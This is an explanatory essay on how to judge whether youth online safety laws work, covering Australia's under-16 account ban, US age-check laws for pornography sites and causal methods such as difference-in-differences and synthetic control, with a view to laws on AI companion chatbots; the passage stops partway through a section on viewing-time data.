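# How to Tell Whether Youth Online Safety Laws Work Before Applying Them to AI Chatbots

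## What do youth online safety laws require, and what would count as working?

Youth online safety laws require companies that run websites, apps and games to treat children differently from adults. Some bar children from a service, while others limit how long children may use it or what the company may do with their data. An early US law, passed in 1998, covers children's personal data. Most of the others date from the 2010s and 2020s.

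Australia shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a law works. Since 10 December 2025, the main social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Five weeks after the rule began, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, cited the number of accounts affected as evidence that the law "is working" in *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, instead surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule began and again about three months after. According to its report *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

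Neither figure shows that the law works. Australia has fewer than two and a half million residents aged 10 to 16, so platforms closed roughly two accounts for each of them, many of which must have been spares or long unused. The survey is better evidence because it counts children instead of accounts, but having an account is not a harm, and nobody observed what share of children would have had one without the law.

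### Four kinds of law

Age-check laws are the narrowest kind. They let a company keep offering its service but require it to establish first that the user is old enough. Louisiana has required this of pornography sites since January 2023. These laws depend on age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, from a self-declared birth date to facial estimation or an identity document.

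A minimum age for accounts bars a whole age group from having them, whatever the content. Australia's rule was the first of its kind for under-16s, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among the countries moving towards similar legislation. The Australian rule places a duty only on platforms, and children and parents face no penalty. Because it covers only accounts, a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube videos without logging in, and neither the child nor YouTube has broken the rule.

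Time limits let children use a service but restrict their hours. Since 2021, game companies in China may let under-18s play online only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Duties on data and design require companies to change their products but let children use them for as long as they like. Under Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, in full effect since September 2021, services that children are likely to use must default to high privacy settings and normally keep location tracking off.

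In practice these requirements overlap. A minimum age or a time limit for children fails if companies can't tell who is a child, so each usually comes with an age check. The British code is the exception, because a company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the child's settings.

Lawmakers are now applying the same tools to AI chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, AI systems designed or used for ongoing personal conversation. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

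### From legal duty to harm

These laws affect children's wellbeing indirectly. A law puts a duty on a company, the company changes something, and that changes what children encounter or use, which makes their lives better or worse. Evaluators call an explicit account of these steps a theory of change, and eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) sets one out for the Australian rule. Age checks and account removals should leave fewer under-16s with accounts. Under-16s should then spend less time on the platforms and encounter less bullying, less self-harm content and fewer unwanted approaches. They should also sleep better, exercise more and spend more time with friends. Better mental health should come last, and some of the later steps may take five to ten years.

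A law can fail at the first step because companies do too little or do it badly. Half of the surveyed children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator's March 2026 compliance update, also describes platforms that let children repeat the same age check until it returned a result of 16 or over, so a platform could report having an age check while the child kept the account.

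Companies can also take real action that changes little for children. About 13% of the surveyed children had an account before the rule and none afterwards, but most of them kept using restricted platforms without one. Some children keep using a restricted service by getting around the restriction (circumvention), for example with a false birth date or a VPN, which is software that disguises a user's location. Others move to a service that the law does not cover or that does not comply with it (substitution).

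Even if a law reduces children's exposure, it may not reduce harm. A child who stops scrolling at midnight but plays an online game instead may sleep no better. eSafety is watching for unintended consequences, including isolation and migration to less regulated platforms. It notes that some of the children most at risk online, including LGBTIQ+ children, also benefit a good deal from being online. It also says that social media use and mental health affect each other. If a child uses social media because they are unhappy, taking it away may not make them much happier.

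So success at one link does not prove success at the next. If hardly any child lost access, a later rise in average wellbeing probably had another cause, and a disappointing result is better evidence about enforcement than about whether keeping children off social media would help them. eSafety applied similar reasoning to its own three-month results, saying it could not judge the intended outcomes because the conditions for change did not yet exist.

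Each link has its own kind of evidence. Output measures count what companies did, exposure measures count what children met or used, and harm measures count what happened to children as a result. For the four kinds of law they might look like this:

| Kind of law | Output measure | Exposure measure | Harm measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Sites that check ages | Under-18s who saw pornography in the past month | Distress that young people report after seeing it |
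| Minimum age for accounts | Accounts removed | Hours that under-16s spend on restricted platforms | Bullying, self-harm, lost sleep |
| Time limits | Late-night logins blocked | Hours of play per week | Lost sleep, missed schoolwork |
| Data and design duties | Services with private default settings | Messages to children from unknown adults | Grooming and sexual extortion |

The Australian survey's headline figure is account-holding, a rather weak measure of exposure because a child may rarely open an account or may watch every day without one. The share of children who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, less than half as much as account-holding fell.

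Output measures dominate the early news about any law because companies can supply them within days, but a running total never falls. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed more than 750,000 Australian accounts by the end of June. By December the total had passed 1.5 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Better detection would produce that rise, but so would children opening a new account each time Meta closes the last one, since every closure adds to the total. Wells suggested that every deactivated account could mean one more young person with free time for life offline, which treats a measure from the table's first column as evidence of an effect beyond its last.

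Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, set a different standard. In eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, she argued that a safety law succeeds by reducing harm and resetting norms, and that speed limits are not a failure just because some people speed. This fairly answers anyone who treats each remaining under-16 account as proof of failure. It also commits her to measuring harm, since the case for speed limits rests on crash records, not on the number of speeding fines.

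### What would have happened anyway

Even a good measure of harm needs a comparison. Suppose a country orders a video app to lock out under-16s after 10 p.m., hoping they will sleep more. Before the law, 44% of the country's under-16s sleep less than eight hours on a school night. Six months later, the figure in the eastern province is 35%, and a minister credits the law with a nine-point fall.

The minister has left out the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same children over the same period without the law. No one can observe it directly. But suppose that a court case delayed the law in the western province for a year. The share there also began at 44%, and it fell to 40% without the lock, perhaps because schools had moved to a later start. The delay created a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a rule and not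 others, so that researchers can compare the two groups. The comparison suggests that the law would account for five of the nine points, but this estimate depends heavily on the west being a good stand-in for the east.

Those five points are an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being covered by a law, whether or not the person or the platform obeys it. Suppose the lock worked on only half of the eastern children because the other half had given false birth dates. If it made no difference to that other half, it reduced short sleep by ten points among the children it locked out. A legislator considering the same law with the same weak enforcement needs the five-point figure. Comparing the children who were locked out with those who evaded the lock would be an unreliable way to estimate the ten-point effect, because the children who evaded it were probably the most inclined to stay up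 late and would have slept less anyway. eSafety plans a roughly similar comparison, between children who adhere to the restrictions and children who do not, because a national law left it with no unexposed group. It accepts that this method cannot fully rule out other explanations.

The researchers in the invented country questioned 1,000 children in each province, so the five points are an estimate. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data are compatible with, at a stated level of confidence. At the usual 95% level, researchers who repeated the survey many times and calculated the interval afresh each time would capture the true effect in about 95 cases out of 100. The margin here is

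1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points either way, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 9.2 points. The law probably helped, and the benefit could be trivial or large. With only 200 children per province the interval would run from an improvement of 14.5 points to a worsening of 4.5. Headlines would call that "no effect". In truth the study was too small to tell.

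Whether a study is too small depends on its statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true effect is five points, a survey of 200 children per province has a power of about 18%, and one of 1,000 has about 64%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which here takes nearly 1,500 children per province. Weak enforcement greatly increases the sample needed, because halving an effect roughly quadruples it. If the lock had caught every child and produced the full ten-point effect, about 350 children per province would have been enough for 80% power.

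Real studies also lose participants over time. eSafety began with 4,121 parent-child pairs, expects about half to drop out at each wave, and plans for only 450 to 560 pairs in the last one. Its study will therefore have the least statistical power when slower effects on health might begin to appear.

The Australian survey has no comparison group of children who weren't subject to the law. Without the law, account-holding might well have risen a little between the two surveys, because the children were a few months older and older children more often have accounts. In that case, the law had a larger effect than the ten-point drop suggests. If children were already leaving these platforms, its effect was smaller. eSafety expects its evaluation to give stronger evidence that the law contributed to a change than that it caused one.

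### Complied, changed, worth it

Public argument about these laws often confuses three questions. One is whether companies complied, which is a legal question. In Australia, companies must take "reasonable steps", and the regulator, eSafety, explains that the test considers which steps were open to each company, how effective and costly they were, and which ones the company took. A platform could comply with many 14-year-olds still on it if no reasonable check would have caught them, and it could fail to comply even while its number of underage users was falling. For this reason, eSafety warns against inferring compliance from the account totals and says that its survey doesn't assess compliance either.

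Judging whether the law changed behaviour requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Measuring compliance is not enough, because every platform might obey while children move to an app that the law does not cover, or the law might influence children and parents even where platforms are slow to comply. The share of surveyed children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0% in three months, although most of those with accounts had kept them.

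Judging a law also means deciding whether the change was worth the burdens that came with it. Adults may have to show identity documents or submit to face scans, some children lose friends or support, and companies and regulators spend money. There can also be unplanned harms. In the eSafety survey, for example, the share of children on social media whose parents did not know they used it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Even a small benefit may be worthwhile if a law reaches millions of children at little expense. Studies can estimate each of these benefits and burdens, but someone still has to decide how much adult privacy to give up for a given gain in children's sleep. In the invented country, five points might justify a lock that takes the app's engineers a week to build, but might not justify one that makes every adult upload a passport.

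## How can a law's effect be separated from everything else that changes?

The five-point estimate for the invented late-night lock came from subtracting the western province's fall in short sleep from the eastern province's. This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group covered by a law and subtracts the change over the same period in a group not covered. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, date it to the 1840s and call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Economists have recently found serious faults in how researchers use it. Studies of online safety laws are especially prone to them because states pass the laws at different times and the same few companies serve every state.

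### The basic calculation

Suppose one US state passes a law on companion chatbots and another does not. Researchers ask teenagers in both states whether they used a companion chatbot in the past week, once before the law takes effect and again a year later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| State without the law | 38% | 36% | −2 points |

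The estimated effect is

(after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law) = (34 − 40) − (36 − 38) = −4 points.

Repeating the minister's mistake of looking only at the state with the law would give a fall of six points. Comparing the two states only after the law began would give a gap of two points, but would miss that the law state started out higher. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other state's two-point fall from the law state's own starting point of 40%, which gives a counterfactual of 38%. The actual figure was 34%.

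Like the estimate for the lock, this is an intention-to-treat effect, and it applies only to the state that passed the law. The other state's legislature may have decided against the law because fewer children there were getting into trouble, in which case the law might do less there.

Four survey figures go into the estimate, and each has its own sampling error. If every survey questioned a fresh sample of 1,000 teenagers, the 95% margin would be

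1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.66 + 0.38 × 0.62 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 1,000] ≈ 0.060,

or six points either way, so the data would be compatible with anything from a ten-point fall to a two-point rise. For an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point effect, the researchers would need about 4,600 teenagers per state in each survey. They could manage with fewer if they questioned the same teenagers both times, because a teenager's earlier habits predict later ones.

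Researchers who combine many places must also decide whether to count each place equally or weight it by population. Baker and colleagues teach the method with the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and its effect on adult deaths. When they count every county equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the states that expanded the programme and by 9.1 in those that did not, which suggests almost no effect. When they weight counties by population, deaths rose by 3.7 in the expansion states and 6.3 in the others, which suggests that the expansion prevented 2.6 deaths per 100,000 adults. The unweighted estimate describes the effect in the average county, while the weighted estimate describes the effect on the average adult. For a chatbot law, the effect on the average teenager is usually the better one to estimate, but researchers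 should commit to that choice before they see the results.

### Parallel trends

The estimate of −4 is right only if use in the law state would also have fallen by two points without the law. The assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law is called parallel trends. It allows for permanent differences between the states, such as one being richer or its teenagers always having spent more time online. But if use was going to fall faster in the law state anyway, the estimate is wrong by the size of that extra fall.

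Legislatures don't pass laws at random, so there is often reason to doubt that states with and without a law would otherwise have followed the same trend. A state that legislates because its teenagers have always used chatbots heavily may still follow the same trend as other states. One that legislates after an unusually bad year is more of a problem. Suppose use there is normally 37%, and a short-lived craze raised it to 40% just before the vote. Use would probably have dropped back without the law, and difference-in-differences would attribute the drop to the law.

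Comparing the law state with another state that also stood at 40% that year can backfire, even though it seems an obvious remedy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a review of the field by Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), explains that if the two groups normally have different levels but follow the same trend, matching them on a single year's figure tends to select comparison places that were having an odd year. Those places then return to normal, and their return distorts the estimate.

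A law's estimated effect also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or in proportions. Suppose use fell from 40% to 25% in a state with the law and from 20% to 10% in a state without it. Use fell by 15 points in the first state and 10 in the second, so the law seems to have cut use by five points. But use halved in the second state. If it would also have halved in the first without the law, it would have reached 20%, so the law seems to have kept use five points higher than it would have been. The first calculation assumes that the two states would have changed by the same number of points, and the second that they would have changed by the same proportion, and they can't both be right. The choice hardly matters when the states start close together. If the second state had instead fallen from 38% to 36%, the first state's expected level without the law would be 38%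 using points and 37.9% using proportions.

### What earlier years can reveal

Researchers can at least check whether outcomes in the two states followed similar trends before the law. An event study does this by repeating the difference-in-differences calculation for every available period, comparing each one with the last period before the law.

Suppose there were three half-yearly surveys before the chatbot law and one after. Use in the law state was higher than in the other state by 2.5 points, then 1.5, then 2, and after the law it was 2 points lower than in the other state. Subtracting the last gap before the law from each gap gives event-study estimates of +0.5, −0.5, 0 and −4. On a plot, the estimates from before the law lie close to zero and the one from after it is sharply lower. That drop is harder to attribute to other causes than a drop in a gap that had already been shrinking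 for years.

A clear break after parallel trends still doesn't prove that the law caused the change. Roth and colleagues cite an example from the economists Kahn-Lang and Lang. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about 13 and then diverge, and 13 is also the age at which Jewish boys have a bar mitzvah. An event study would show parallel trends before 13 and a clear break then, but it would be absurd to conclude that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. A chatbot law's effect might be misread in the same way if a popular new app happened to spread first in one of the two states just after the law started.

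Researchers usually test whether the differences in trend before the law are distinguishable from zero and, if they aren't, treat the assumption of parallel trends as safe. But a small or noisy survey can miss a real difference. Roth and colleagues describe a case in which the two groups are drifting apart at a steady rate and the law does nothing. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the drift before the law, and the later estimate is equally precise, the same drift has a 50% chance of appearing afterwards as a statistically significant effect of the law, compared with the 5% chance of a false alarm that the usual standard is supposed to allow.

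*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2020) showed that studies that pass a test for matching trends before a law takes effect can be more biased, on average, than all studies taken together. If the groups are on different trends, the studies that pass are the ones where chance hid the difference, and the same chance fluctuation can distort the estimate of the law's effect.

In the Medicaid example, the estimates for the years before 2014 average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, which is larger than all but one of the estimates for the years after the expansion. The plot can look reassuring because none of the earlier estimates differs significantly from zero, but Baker and colleagues conclude that those years neither support nor refute the assumption. They warn against judging such plots by eye.

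Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, offer a better way to use the same information. They ask how far from parallel the trends could plausibly be, instead of requiring them to be exactly parallel. One version of their method assumes that the unexplained divergence after the law is at most M times the largest divergence between neighbouring periods before it. With M = 1, the two states may drift apart after the law by as much as they ever did between two consecutive earlier surveys.

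In the chatbot example, the gap between the states was 2.5 points, then 1.5, then 2, so the largest earlier movement was one point. Leaving sampling error aside, the effect is between −5 and −3 if M = 1, and between −6 and −2 if M = 2. The range reaches zero only at M = 4. A sceptic would have to believe that something other than the law moved the states apart by four times the largest movement in the earlier surveys. Roth and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely publish this breakdown value, the size of violation that would overturn the conclusion.

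Results from real data are less clear. In the Medicaid example, the largest earlier movement was about four deaths per 100,000. With M = 1, the first-year estimate of −2.6 becomes a range from −6.6 to 1.4, which widens to between −11.1 and 5.1 when sampling error is included. The ranges for later years are wider still, because the states have had more time to diverge. This matters for youth laws because any effects on health may take years to appear.

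A breakdown value is also only as reliable as the pre-law history it is based on. If the years before a law were calm and the year after it brought a wave of new chatbots, even a breakdown value of M = 4 might not be enough to credit the law with the change.

### When states adopt at different times

Youth safety laws rarely take effect in only one state. When states adopt similar laws at different dates, a pattern called staggered adoption, it should be easier to isolate the laws' effect, because an unrelated change is unlikely to occur in several states just as each one's law begins. For years, researchers analysed such cases with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each state its own baseline and each period a shift common to all states, then estimates a single effect of having a law. With two groups and two periods, this gives exactly the same estimate as difference-in-differences,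 and researchers assumed that it worked just as well with many groups and periods.

*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the regression's estimate is, in general, a weighted average of every possible two-group, two-period comparison in the data. Some of those comparisons use states that already have the law as the comparison group for states that have just adopted it. If the law's effect changes over time, outcomes in the earlier states are still changing because of their own laws, so they no longer indicate what would have happened without one.

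This can go badly wrong. Suppose only the laws affect weekly chatbot use. State A's law cuts use by two points in its first year and by six in its second. State B adopts its law a year after State A, and that law immediately cuts use by two points.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 40% | 38% | 34% |
| State B (law from year 3) | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| State C (no law) | 40% | 40% | 40% |

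To estimate the effect of B's law using A as the comparison, take the changes from year 2 to year 3. B fell by two points. A fell by four, from an effect of −2 to an effect of −6. The estimate is

(38 − 40) − (34 − 38) = −2 − (−4) = +2.

The law in B reduced chatbot use, but the calculation shows an increase of the same size. The error is entirely due to A's law working better in its second year.

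A researcher with data only from A and B would also compare A with B from year 1 to year 2, which correctly gives −2. The regression weights the two comparisons equally here, so its estimate is exactly zero, although both laws worked in every year they were in force. Adding state C changes the estimate to −2, but the true average over the three state-years with a law (−2, −6 and −2) is −3.3. The regression gives no weight to the six-point effect in A's second year under the law. In longer datasets, such effects can even get negative weight, so a bigger benefit makes the law look worse.

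Researchers can fix this by choosing the comparisons deliberately. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) defines a separate effect in each period for each group of places that adopted a law at the same time. To estimate it, researchers take the group's change since the last period before its law and subtract the change over the same time in places that still have no law. In the example, B and C can both serve as comparisons for A in year 2, but only C can in year 3. The method recovers effects of −2 and −6 for A and −2 for B. Researchers then average these using weights they choose and can defend, such as the number of teenagers in each state.

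Stacked designs are another way to get a similar result. Researchers build a small dataset around each adoption, with the places that adopted and others that had not yet adopted, and then analyse all the datasets together. This method is simple to explain, but Roth and colleagues point out that the weight each dataset receives depends on how many places adopted at that time and how much the presence of a law varies within the dataset. The combined result may therefore not describe the effect on the average teenager or the average state.

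Researchers can also use imputation, which predicts what would have happened in each place without the law, using only data from periods when no law was in force. They then subtract the prediction from what did happen. Imputation usually gives more precise estimates than Callaway and Sant'Anna's method because it uses all the periods before the law together, while their method measures change from the last one. However, imputation requires trends to have been parallel for longer.

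No statistical method can replace a missing comparison. Without state C, nobody could estimate the effects in year 3, because by then both remaining states have a law. Even with C, the estimate for a second year under the law comes from A alone. A plot of the averages would show an effect growing from −2 to −6. In real data, that might mean that such laws take time to work, or only that the first state's law was stronger.

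To check how often the older regression misled people in practice, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. The old and new methods gave opposite signs in 12% to 15% of comparisons, depending on which new method he used. Much of this disagreement was noise. The two estimates had opposite signs and a statistically significant difference between them in less than 4% of cases. Hull estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance that the older regression produces a statistically significant result with the wrong sign.

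So using the regression isn't enough reason to dismiss an older study. The corrected methods also give less precise estimates. Standard errors were on average 9% larger with imputation and 40% larger with the kind of averaging that Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed. A 40% increase is roughly what a researcher would get by discarding half the sample. I still expect online safety laws to be among the worse cases for the regression, because enforcement often builds up gradually and the effects may grow with it. Hull also found that sign changes were more common when more of the places had the policy throughout the data. Chatbot studies will have this problem if data collection starts after half the states have legislated.

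### When only one place has a law

Sometimes a single state or country adopts a law first and no other place resembles it closely. Synthetic control compares that place with a weighted mix of places without the law, chosen to match it before the law began. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy.

Suppose that before the law, chatbot use was rising in the state that passed it, but faster in state P and more slowly in state Q.

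| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law state | 30% | 35% | 40% | 34% |
| State P | 36% | 43% | 50% | 46% |
| State Q | 24% | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Half P, half Q | 30% | 35% | 40% | 38% |

Neither P nor Q is a good comparison by itself. Difference-in-differences from survey 3 gives an effect of −2 with P and −6 with Q. An equal mix of the two matches the law state in all three earlier surveys. After the law, the mix is at 38%, so the estimated effect is −4. In practice, a computer searches for the weights, which normally can't be negative and must add up to one.

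When only one state has passed a law, researchers can't calculate a confidence interval in the ordinary way, so they usually turn to placebo tests. They pretend that each state without a law had passed one on the same date, build a synthetic control for it and record the gap that follows. These gaps show how much states differ from their synthetic controls when no law is involved. If there are 19 other states and the state with the law has the largest gap of all 20, a result that extreme would occur by chance about one time in 20. With only nine other states, the lowest possible probability is one in ten, however large the effect. A state can also have a large gap simply because its synthetic control never matched it well, so researchers often divide each state's gap after the law's date by its gap before it.

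Placebo tests are also useful for difference-in-differences. Researchers can pretend the law began a year earlier than it did, or look at an outcome the law should not affect, such as traffic accidents among pensioners. An apparent effect in either case means something other than the law produced it.

With 20 states to mix and only three surveys from before the law, a computer can often find weights that match the law state by luck, and there is no reason to expect a lucky match to continue afterwards. Companion chatbots are too new for long histories of their use to exist. A state with unusually high use can be impossible to match, because no weighted average of lower figures can reach its level.

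Each design has different strengths:

| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether an outcome moved | How much of the movement the law caused |
| Difference-in-differences | Whether the law state moved differently from others | Whether the law or another local event was responsible |
| Event study | When the states diverged, and whether they were diverging already | That they would have stayed together without the law |
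| Staggered adoption with sound comparisons | The average effect of several similar laws as time passes | Effects after every state has adopted |
| Synthetic control | The effect in one unusual place with a long record | Small effects, or effects where few other places exist |

All of these designs except the before-and-after comparison need a place without the law. If a law covers a whole country, researchers can look for a comparison country. They can also use regression discontinuity, which compares people just below and just above a cut-off, such as a sixteenth birthday.

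### How online rules spoil the comparison

Companies usually act before a law takes effect. Suppose chatbot operators begin restricting teenagers' accounts several months early, so that use in the law state has already dropped from 40% to 37% by the time of the "before" survey. The calculation becomes (34 − 37) − (36 − 38), which gives an estimated drop of one point when the true effect was four. Teenagers may also rush to open accounts before the deadline, which would make the baseline too high and the law look more effective than it was.

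When people respond to a law before it takes effect, researchers can measure from a date before anyone responded. *Anticipation*, a guide to software for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, explains how to treat the last few periods before a law as already affected. Each period set aside this way leaves one fewer for checking earlier trends, and the first places to adopt a law may drop out of the study because they have no unaffected period left. The guide recommends choosing how many periods to set aside based on the policy's history, such as when lawmakers announced or signed it. Trying different numbers until the earlier trends look flat would defeat the purpose of checking them.

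A company may also change its product everywhere because of one state's law, since running a single version is cheaper than running fifty. Suppose the chatbot law leads operators to adopt the same protections in both states, and these cut use by four points in each. Use then falls from 38% to 32% in the state without the law and still falls from 40% to 34% in the state with it, so the estimate is zero even though the law reduced use in both. Difference-in-differences measures only the extra change in the covered state, so a result near zero may mean that a law failed or that it changed the product for the whole country. Records of where and when each company changed its product can at least show which is more likely. If the change was nationwide, researchers need a comparison group that it did not reach, perhaps in another country or among users of services that stayed the same.

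A law in one state can change the data from the states it is compared with. Suppose a website gets 1,000 visits a day from each of two states, and after a law starts in one of them, 100 of its daily visits go through VPNs that make them appear to come from the other. Traffic data will show 900 visits from the state with the law and 1,100 from its neighbour. The estimated effect is a fall of 200 visits, although nobody has stopped visiting. Studies of age checks on pornography sites face this problem. Surveys avoid it by asking people where they live, but they can't remove social spillovers. If teenagers in one state leave an app, their friends across the border may lose interest too, and the law's effect will look smaller than it is. Comparing the state with the law separately with nearby and distant states helps, because these social spillovers should be strongest close to the border.

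Legislatures often adopt several policies at once. A state that restricts companion chatbots may also ban phones in schools in the same year, and comparing it with a state that did neither gives the combined effect of the two policies. The cleanest comparison is with a state that banned phones in schools but didn't restrict chatbots. Researchers can also use adults as a further comparison, a method economists call a triple difference. If adults' use fell by one point more in the state with the chatbot law than in the other, researchers would subtract that point from the four-point estimate for teenagers, leaving three. This removes the effect of local changes that affect all ages equally, but not the effect of a school phone ban, which applies to teenagers and not to adults.

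Finally, there are often too few states. A survey of 100,000 teenagers in two states still contains only two states, and more interviews can't reveal whether one of them had an odd year. Suppose that local events typically push a state's chatbot use about two points (one standard deviation) above or below the common trend from one survey to the next. The difference between two states then has a 95% margin of

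1.96 × √(2² + 2²) ≈ 5.5 points,

even if the researchers question every teenager in both. The four-point estimate would be inconclusive.

Standard errors that treat every teenager as independent evidence don't account for the shocks that people in the same state share. The usual correction is to cluster the errors by state, which allows for those shocks. Roth and colleagues warn that clustering can perform poorly unless there are many states with the law and many without it. Alternatives, such as reassigning the law among states at random many times, as in a placebo test, need further assumptions, for example about how states came to adopt the law. Specialists also disagree about the level at which to cluster. Baker and colleagues cluster by county, although states decided whether to expand Medicaid, and they acknowledge that this choice is open to dispute.

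Comparing more states would make the margin much smaller. With the same two-point local shocks, five states with a law and twenty without one would reduce it to about two points, provided that the shocks in different states are unrelated.

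## Did age checks on pornography sites reduce viewing?

US age-check laws for pornography sites are close to ideal for these methods because many states adopted nearly identical laws at different times. Louisiana's took effect on 1 January 2023, and 25 states had one in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The best available estimate is that the restrictions cut the time adults in these states spent on pornography sites by about 10%. Nobody has a comparable estimate for children, whom legislators wanted to protect.

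### Closed in one state, open in the next

Louisiana's law, which most later laws copy closely, applies to websites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. These sites must check visitors' ages with a government identity document or a commercial verification service. In Louisiana, sites that don't comply risk fines of up to $5,000 a day. Social media platforms that carry some pornography are exempt. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version against a challenge from the pornography industry's trade association.

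Pornhub, the largest of the sites, blocked everyone, adults included, in nearly every state that passed a law rather than check identity documents. The exceptions are Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages for it, and Ohio, where it argues the law doesn't apply to it. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. Both belong to a Czech company that states would find hard to fine.

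The blocks created an unusually clear natural experiment because each began on a known date, covered the whole state and stopped at the border, while two very similar free sites remained available. Some companies also made changes in states without these laws. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification services on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no such law, and on more than 1,500 in both Georgia and Texas. Studies that use states like New York for comparison may therefore slightly understate the effect. But Pornhub, by far the biggest site to restrict access, did so state by state.

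In Texas, Pornhub's block on users mattered more than the law. The law was due to start in September 2023, but Pornhub fought it in court and didn't block users there until March 2024. Searches for Pornhub in Texas fell only after the block. The US studies therefore mostly measure the effect of the largest site shutting off access, which isn't quite the same as the effect of it checking ages.

### What people searched for

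In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied Google searches using a form of synthetic control that can handle many states whose laws started on different dates. Over the first three months of a law, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would have been without it. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and searches for "VPN" were 23.6% higher.

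Those percentages make the shift to XVideos look bigger than it was, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, there would be about 147 and 148 after it. The total falls by roughly a quarter, from 400 to 295, and XVideos gains about a third of the searches that Pornhub loses. The two sites have only about 40% of the market, so this calculation can't show how searches for pornography as a whole changed.

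The researchers pre-registered the study, meaning they published their plan before running the main analysis. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), their preprint, shows that they wrote the plan after examining Louisiana, and that they later shortened the list of search terms and dropped a planned placebo test. They also reran the analysis in 800 ways for each search term. Searches for Pornhub fell and searches for XVideos rose in at least 98% of these versions, and VPN searches rose in 81%. The contrary results all came from versions that dated each law from the day it passed, often months before anyone lost access, so they do little to weaken the finding.

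In Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open behind an age check, searches for the site fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 across all the states studied. In that one state, the age check seems to have put people off searching about as much as a complete block did elsewhere.

But searches are an imperfect measure of viewing. Someone who has bookmarked a site may never search for it, and someone who knows that Pornhub is blocked may stop searching and open it through a VPN. Someone can also search for a VPN once and use it for years. Google reports searches relative to their peak, not as a count, and doesn't give the searcher's age. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for the two sites closely track visits, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but that relationship may not hold in a state where one of the sites won't load.

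Two other studies of Google searches found a similar pattern. Spencer (2025) used difference-in-differences and, according to a summary by the economists Brown, Davis and Pope, found that interest moved from sites that complied to sites that did not. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, ran an event study and found that searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47% in the week Pornhub blocked a state, then faded over about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and stayed roughly 25% higher. Ford suggests that the VPN searches faded because people had found a way round the block, but they would also have faded if people had lost interest, and we can't tell which from search data.

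Ford goes much further and concludes that the laws' costs exceed their benefits. He estimates that there are 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17, so a law passes his test only if

share of minors deterred / share of adults deterred > 25 × (benefit per adult / harm per minor).

No one has measured either share, so he relies on general surveys of VPN use. He puts the left-hand side at 1.25, apparently by dividing the 40% of young people who use VPNs by the 32% of all adults who do. That looks like a mistake, because young people use VPNs more and so should be deterred less, which would make the ratio smaller than one. Correcting it would strengthen his case against the laws, but the result would still depend on how he weighs harm to a child against an adult's freedom to watch.

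Biometric Update, a trade publication that covers the companies selling age checks, called the paper "pseudoscience" in *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs*. It objected that searches for VPNs don't show that minors are evading the checks, and that one of the laws' main aims is to stop young children from coming across pornography by accident. Both points are fair, and Ford acknowledges that Google doesn't separate minors from adults. They undermine his conclusion about costs and benefits but not his findings about searches, which broadly agree with those of Lang and colleagues.

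### Where 100 hours went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured viewing time directly, using data from about 550,000 phones and computers from 2022 to 2024. The data came from Comscore, a market research company that recruits people to install tracking software. Comscore records where each panel member lives, so it still counts visits made through a VPN and assigns them to the right state.

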